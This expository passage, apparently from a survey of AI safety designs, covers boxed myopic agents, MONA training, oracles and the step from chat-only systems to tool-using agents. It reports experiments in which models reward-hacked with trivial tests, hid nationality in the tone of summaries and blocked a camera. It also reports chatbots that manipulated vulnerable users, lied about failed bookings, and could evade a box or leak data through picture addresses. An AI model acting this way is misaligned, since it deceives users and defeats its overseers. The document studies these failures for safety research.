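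The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode only. The operator can press a button to leave at any time. The computer then ends the episode before the door opens and sets the reward to 0 for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts a new episode.

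If an episode has 20 steps and the operator leaves after step 12, for example, the agent receives no reward for the last eight steps. The agent might be able to persuade the operator to go out and acquire power on its behalf, but the episode's total reward would be final before the operator could begin. Persuading the operator to leave early would only reduce that total.

Cohen and colleagues express this with a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to control a quantity only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward it is maximising. In their diagram, arrows lead from the agent's actions to the state of the room and from there to the rewards. Arrows also run between the room and the outside world in both directions, but only between episodes, so no path leads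 from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

The argument also requires that no information leave the room while the door is closed. Otherwise, the agent might affect the outside world in time to change its reward. The design therefore requires a room that blocks every known way for information to travel, and a computer with a formally verified operating system and no outside connection. The evolved circuits that picked up radio signals from nearby computers show why ordinary walls would not be enough.

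The agent learns partly from a second person, the mentor, who chooses its actions for whole episodes. The mentor does this less often as the agent expects to learn less from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given margin, the agent's expected reward per episode will fall short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. They expect the agent to do far better than the mentor, because it would draw every possible conclusion from its observations. But no one could build it, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

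### Making the agent believe that the outside world is irrelevant

The diagram describes the real room, but the agent plans with a model it has learned. At the start of each episode, it picks the single most probable model of the world and finds the best policy under that model. An agent that wrongly believes the outside world affects its reward may still try to influence that world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behaviour.

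The agent never sees beyond the room, but a sufficiently advanced one would probably infer that an outside world exists. It might also model its reward as either the number the operator enters or the number stored in a memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience perfectly. An agent that used the stored-number model might try to trick the operator into starting a process that would change the cell after the operator left. This resembles the delusion box, except that the agent would use a person to alter the signal.

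The agent's experience does not distinguish the two models, so its initial weights have to. Cohen and colleagues represent each model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine predicts observations and rewards using a work tape with only ℓ cells. Between episodes, it makes no predictions but can use an unlimited tape.

A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can calculate what happened outside after the episode ends. To predict the rewards, the stored-reward model has to calculate during the episode what the operator will do after leaving, which presumably takes extra memory. The prior therefore gives a model with ℓ memory cells a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*,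 also count the machine's internal states, because doubling their number is equivalent to adding one memory cell.

Suppose the true model needs 100 cells and the stored-reward model needs 110, and they are otherwise equal. With β = 1/2, the stored-reward model starts with 1/1,024 of the true model's weight. If both always make the same predictions, this ratio never changes. If their predictions differ, the data may by chance favour the stored-reward model, but the probability that this keeps putting it ahead of the true model is at most 1/1,024. With β = 1/10, the probability is at most one in ten billion.

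The safety result requires a definition of a harmless model. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the thing it predicts as the reward does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their Space Requirements Assumption then says that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. From this they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

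lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every chosen model is benign) = 1.

The proof is by contradiction. With enough experience, the agent's chosen model becomes accurate about the results of its own behaviour. A severe enough penalty also makes it very likely that, from some episode on, the chosen model needs no more memory than the true one. If the agent then chose a model that was not benign, that model would, by the assumption, need more memory than the true one, which contradicts the previous step.

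The theorem does not specify when the agent will drop the last dangerous model, and for any fixed β there is some chance that it never will. A more severe penalty reduces that chance, but presumably also makes the agent slower to accept the complex models it needs for its work. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about the early period. They expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends its reward, especially if mentors demonstrate this, and well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

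Their evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin, and they call it preliminary. For each of ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard, they found the smallest neural network that performed above the median. They used the width of the network's largest layer as a stand-in for memory. This width ranged from 8 units for a task with 3 state variables to 1,600 for a task with 24, but another task with 24 variables needed only 400. Choosing good actions in a task is also different from predicting everything that happens in it. They suggest that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

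The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

### What the operator still has to judge

Boxed Myopic AI has no incentive to influence the outside world, but it has an incentive to influence the operator. If the operator asks it to solve a problem, the agent earns its reward by giving a convincing solution. Being correct helps only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct solution.

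Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can discover the mistakes and adjust the procedure. For example, if a proposal fails, a better-informed team can ask in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal. This seems too relaxed about proposals that would do serious damage if they failed. The agent has no reason to cause or avoid harm outside the room, and an operator may carry out a faulty plan in good faith.

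They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing, so they conclude that the agent could hardly make the threat credible. That conclusion depends on the operator recognising which later actions would carry out the threat, since the agent might get the operator to carry it out unknowingly.

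Two variants are meant to produce correct answers. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other rewards an agent for text that helps the operator predict events, based on how the operator's stated confidence compares with a record of what later happened. When predicting that record, the agent assumes its actions cannot affect it, so it has no reason to rig the results. Without the room, the agent would have an incentive to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

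The basic design's protection limits the feedback the agent can receive. The reward has to be final before the operator leaves, so the operator cannot test a proposed drug in a laboratory and reward the agent if it works. A counterfactual oracle can earn rewards based on real trials, but only for answers that nobody has read.

### Shortening the horizon instead of sealing the room

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to agents that developers can train today. They consider it sensible to restrict an agent to low-risk actions when people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to achieve a given result. A general-purpose agent usually has many ways to achieve the same result, so they change how the agent is rewarded during training instead of restricting its action space.

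Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two of its steps to work together. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits early actions with the rewards that come later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each action only with its own reward:

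π(*s*ᵢ) = arg max [*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, π(*s*ᵢ)) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, π(*s*ᵢ))].

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan if the overseer sees their value, but it gains nothing from a step whose usefulness only the agent understands.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same test for incentives that was used in the sealed-room diagram. In ordinary training, a path leads from an action to every later state and reward, but under MONA the path ends at the current step's reward and approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick for later, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

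MONA does not require a sealed room, so an agent trained this way could use a browser or run programs. Within an episode, it is also stricter than Boxed Myopic AI. The boxed agent could say something at step 3 to win a higher rating at step 15, while MONA's training would give the earlier remark no credit for that rating. But MONA limits only what training encourages, whereas the theorem about the boxed agent describes how a planner chooses. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a model could still use any undesired strategies it had learned elsewhere.

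### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. This grade had one tenth the weight of the reward for the code.

Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get a grade of 0.9, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. If we ignore some small penalties, the rewards are:

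| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

The last two columns show the credit for writing the tests. Ordinary training gives more credit to trivial tests because they make the next step easier, while MONA gives trivial and non-trivial tests the same credit.

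After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model would typically write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called the standard sorting function. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected learning in subtle ways.

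The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. By design, the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

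Ordinary training produced a model that exceeded this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for an otherwise identical Welsh one. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

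The monitor may have had little to do with why the model hid nationality. In one run the experimenters accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still hid it in the tone. They suggest the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it is weaker evidence that penalties from a monitor cause them.

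The third experiment used a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the intended behaviour was to push in one box. An agent could earn almost twice as much by using a box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents with long planning horizons did this, while a MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box. When the experimenters started from a neural network that always blocked the camera, MONA training removed this behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

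These experiments cover two-step tasks and a toy world, all designed so that an agent could gain reward through a trick. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid in auctions, ordinary training did not converge on the expected collusion, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### What approval may depend on, and what it costs

MONA works only if approval does not depend on the action's actual consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which they determined approval for a summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. The action's consequences were again affecting the reward, even though the agent's horizon was still one step.

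They rank ways of forming approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to approve an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. Overseers can also estimate how useful the action will be to the agent, which is less restrictive because judging a plan is easier than making one. They could consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. The method that depends most on outcomes is to play out the whole task and approve whatever received the highest reward, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends the grid-world experiment, treats the choice between these methods as an open problem and warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

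A good overseer can make a short-sighted agent very capable. If the approval equals the value of the best possible policy, the MONA agent's policy is also the best possible. If it equals the value of following an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But MONA will not teach an agent strategies that nobody can recognise as good in advance. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised the best human players in 2016. The move looked like a blunder at first, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training current systems with MONA, both for this reason and because they consider the risks from those systems limited.

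The method also offers no protection within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which requires no preparation in an earlier step. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and it can't do unacceptable damage. As with Osogami's limit on the number of autonomous actions, the protection depends heavily on what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues say the required step might be very short for strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how short.

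Developers can trade some protection for performance by crediting each action with the rewards of the next *M* steps. A longer horizon usually produces a more capable agent and more hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points in total and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. A short-sighted agent can also stumble on the first part of a multi-step hack if that part happens to be rewarded immediately, so MONA does not guarantee that such hacking will never occur.

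### Selection can bring the incentive back

An outer loop that keeps the best performers, like those Krueger and colleagues studied, could undo MONA's protection. For example, a company might train twenty agents with MONA and keep the one that made the most money after deployment. This would select for the later consequences of the agents' actions, which training had ignored.

A counterfactual oracle has the same weakness. Suppose its owners run several versions and keep the one whose published forecasts have been most accurate. In the company experiment, this selection would favour a version that predicts 10.5 over one that predicts 6, because a prediction of 10.5 comes true when it is published. To avoid this, the owners would have to compare versions only on erased answers.

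## How do these designs differ from a chat-only system?

The oracles and boxed agents of the previous section are proposals or small experiments, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. A chatbot without tools resembles an oracle in that it can only produce text, but a text interface alone doesn't provide the safeguards proposed for oracles, such as a list of approved answers or a reward that is final before anyone reads the output.

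### Text in, text out

A chat-only system generates tokens from a fixed vocabulary until it produces an end-of-message marker. A person reads the message and types a reply. The system's next input is the whole conversation so far, usually with the developer's instructions at the top.

If a chat-only system has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token message can carry about 16,600 bits. An answer from a yes-or-no oracle carries one bit, and an answer that picks one company out of five carries about 2.3. The 50-bit password from the section on observations would fit into four tokens.

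The figure of 16,600 bits is an upper limit, because most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages are gibberish. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, a message of the same length could carry about 3,300 bits. The low-bandwidth oracle requires people to judge every possible answer in advance, which nobody could do for that many messages.

The set of possible inputs is just as large, which makes a chat-only system hard to test. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked a chatbot 20 times how to split £97 between oneself and a malaria charity, and every time it gave the full amount to charity. When it discussed the same decision with people who might win the money, it suggested donating £36.70 on average. Maier and colleagues think it was accommodating each user's point of view. Testing only the isolated question would have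 led someone to predict very different advice.

### A limit on delivery, not on knowledge

The room heater can only switch on and off, and the boxed agent gains nothing from events outside its room. A chat-only system has neither kind of limit. Its developers train it on text about nearly everything, including banking, computer security and persuasion, and then restrict how its output leaves the machine.

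Withholding observations from a chat-only system achieves little, since it can infer much of what it has not been told and ask users for more. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that when researchers programmed chatbots to extract personal information, users revealed up to 12.5 times more of it. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, but the result shows that a system's output can greatly increase what it observes.

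Many chat-only systems also write reasoning text before they answer. Training that rewards the answer selects the reasoning too, as an earlier section explained. Developers who monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour might be tempted to penalise whatever the monitor finds. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that using a monitor as a training signal could lead a system to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it.

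### What text can do to a reader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that text alone can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

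The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
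|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations.

One of the experiments also limited the AI's output. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, to the level of the coached debaters. They changed length and speed together, so the result does not show which mattered more. The restricted AI still wrote about 350 words per conversation, enough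 to carry more than 5,000 bits, so the experiment also can't show how persuasive an oracle with a few bits of output would be.

The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more of these claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell the two apart. These are correlations, but they suggest that making a system truthful would not necessarily make it less persuasive.

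The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore seems most dangerous when it leads people to do something they can't undo, such as making a payment or voting.

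The researchers in all these experiments told the AI to persuade, so the results measure what a chat-only system can do with its output, not what it tends to do. Maier and colleagues gave their chatbot no such instruction. Participants with a chance of winning £97 chose to donate an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, yet participants rated the chatbot as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also involved more money and a different charity than the fundraising experiment, so the missing instruction may not be the only reason the results differ.

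Readers can also carry out what a system suggests, which gives it effects far beyond its stated action space. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Among those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a control group who discussed only hobbies, which suggests that people readily say they followed advice. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the first group's figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People reported following advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice.

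Some people who read a chatbot's output do little more than pass it on. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. In some of them, users asked for the exact wording of messages to partners or relatives, appeared to send it unchanged, and came back for the next instruction. A few later told the chatbot that they regretted it. The most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That is a small share of a very large number, and the researchers usually could not observe what users did afterwards.

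### Training on readers' reactions

A chatbot trained on users' reactions earns a reward only when somebody reads its answer, so it has an incentive to influence its readers. A counterfactual oracle does not have this incentive, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation where this incentive can lead. The experiment started with a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in most situations. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which responded with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved replies more likely in the next round.

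Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, and to agree with even the most extreme opinions of those who asked about politics. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. They then acted on the chatbot's advice and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if the experience was pleasant, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The sealed room was designed to prevent an agent's text from affecting its reward through the outside world in the same episode, as happened here. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

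In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to recognise them and treat everyone else properly. Suppose these users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and of honest advice 70% of the time. The chatbot then gets the most approval by encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else honest advice.

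| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Be honest with everyone | 69.2% |
| Encourage only the 2% | 70.4% |

The chatbot can target users only because it can tell the two groups apart. If it could not, it would do best by being honest with everyone. When paid graders rate the answers, a developer can withhold details about the grader, and the model usually has none anyway. But a chatbot's users reveal details about themselves in what they type. The gain from targeting is only 1.2 percentage points, so it would hardly show in average scores. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the targeting either.

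Two remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The training also changed the chatbot's reasoning, even though it included no reasoning text. When Williams and colleagues later asked the model to reason before replying, it almost always justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, usually by appealing to the user's well-being.

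The simulated users were built to be easy to exploit, so these results show what can happen under bad feedback but not how often real users give it. Companies have since reported a milder version of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

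In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot on a rarer signal, the heart that users can attach to its messages. About one message in a thousand receives one. They trained a model to predict the probability of a heart and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of real ones by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The higher weight reduced helpfulness more. When predicted hearts were weighted too heavily, the chatbot ended its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without helping anyone. The predictor also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward them.

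By 2026, some developers had become more cautious about rewarding chatbots for user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots already in use, concludes that models of user reactions are too easy to exploit to serve as a direct reward. For instance, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers instead use these models to produce one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This probably weakens the selection for pleasing users but does not remove it.

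Real users can also give higher ratings to replies that influence them in ways they might later regret. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average. They also found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more distorting one.

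A company can select for users' reactions without training on them. OpenAI compares candidate versions in trials with a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage. In April 2025 it released the flattering version partly because users in the trial liked it, although some expert testers thought something was off. Han and colleagues recommend using their predictor of hearts to help decide which versions to release. Both practices are outer loops like those that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A developer could run one on a chatbot that was never trained on conversations with the public.

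### From text to commands

A chat-only system becomes a tool-using agent when someone adds a parser, a program that looks for commands in the model's text. Suppose the model writes "SEND Anna: The meeting is at three." Without a parser, this line only appears on a screen. A parser would check the first word against a list of commands, pass the name and the message to a mail program, and add "sent" or an error report to the model's next input. The model's weights, vocabulary and probability of writing that line are the same in both cases.

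*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who distinguished a "tool", which calculates the best action and displays it, from an "agent", which calculates the best action and carries it out. He argued that programmers can usually choose either version. If so, the calculation itself provides no protection when someone chooses the agent version.

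A chat system can also contain a parser that nobody intended. Suppose a chat window automatically loads any picture whose address appears in a message. If the model writes an address ending in eleven letters of its choice, the window sends those letters to whoever runs the picture's server, and eleven letters can carry a 50-bit password. The stated interface is still text for a person to read, but the implemented one also lets the model send messages to strangers. The chess agent in an earlier section reached its own goal through a similar bug in a text interface.

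A long plan is much more likely to be carried out in full when a parser replaces the reader. If a reader had a 75% chance of following each suggestion, independently of the others, a ten-step plan would be completed about 6% of the time. A parser attempts every step immediately and exactly as written. Real readers' choices are not independent, since someone who has followed nine instructions will probably follow the tenth. But using a parser removes the chance that a reader will stop because a step looks wrong, since a parser stops only for reasons that a programmer anticipated.

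The parser also returns results, so the agent can correct its mistakes. If an email address is wrong, a tool-using agent receives the error at once and can try another address, while a chat-only system receives this information only if the user comes back and mentions it.

Tools can also make the reader a worse check on the agent, because the reader sees the agent's report of an action instead of the action itself. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit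 New York in such weather.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had acted on real systems outside the intended scope. OpenAI's account is in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

### Five designs side by side

The table compares typical versions of each design. The boxed episodic agent is Boxed Myopic AI. The last two rows assume that developers train the model with rewards.

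| Design | Outputs | Inputs | What is selected for | Is thinking selected? | Routes to self-change | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a narrow action space | A short list of actions | A short list of readings | Expected reward up to the planning horizon | No, if a fixed program does the planning | Any action that can reach its program or hardware | A check between the planner and the world |
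| Low-bandwidth oracle | One answer from an approved list | A question | Reward for the next answer only | Yes, if training rewards the answers | Retraining on results that its answers influenced | The list, and a reward that ignores later answers |
| Boxed episodic agent | Text on a screen | The operator's replies and rewards | Total reward in the current episode | No, because its computation is unlimited | Tampering with its computer, perhaps through the operator | The sealed room, and an episode that ends before the door opens |
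| Chat-only system | Text, up to about 16,600 bits per 1,000 tokens | The conversation, and any stored notes | Prediction of text, then approval by graders and sometimes users | Yes, if rewards depend on the answer | Its own earlier text, stored notes, and transcripts used in later training | The absence of a parser, and the reader's judgement |
| Tool-using agent | Text, some of which runs as commands | The conversation and the results of commands | The same, plus success at tasks | Yes, including its choice of tools | The same, plus any files or code it can edit | The parser's rules, file permissions and isolation from other systems |

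The boxed agent and the chat-only system both write text for a person, but a chatbot's user can act on a message and see how things turn out before rating it, which the sealed room prevents. A developer could make a chatbot more like the boxed agent by training it only on ratings from graders who never act on its answers, and by ignoring users' reactions when choosing which version to release. The developer would then learn less about whether the chatbot's advice works.

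Users, as well as developers, can move a system from one row to another. A user who runs every command a chatbot suggests without reading it, then pastes the result back into the conversation, is doing the parser's job by hand. This makes the chatbot a slow tool-using agent, even though its software has not changed.
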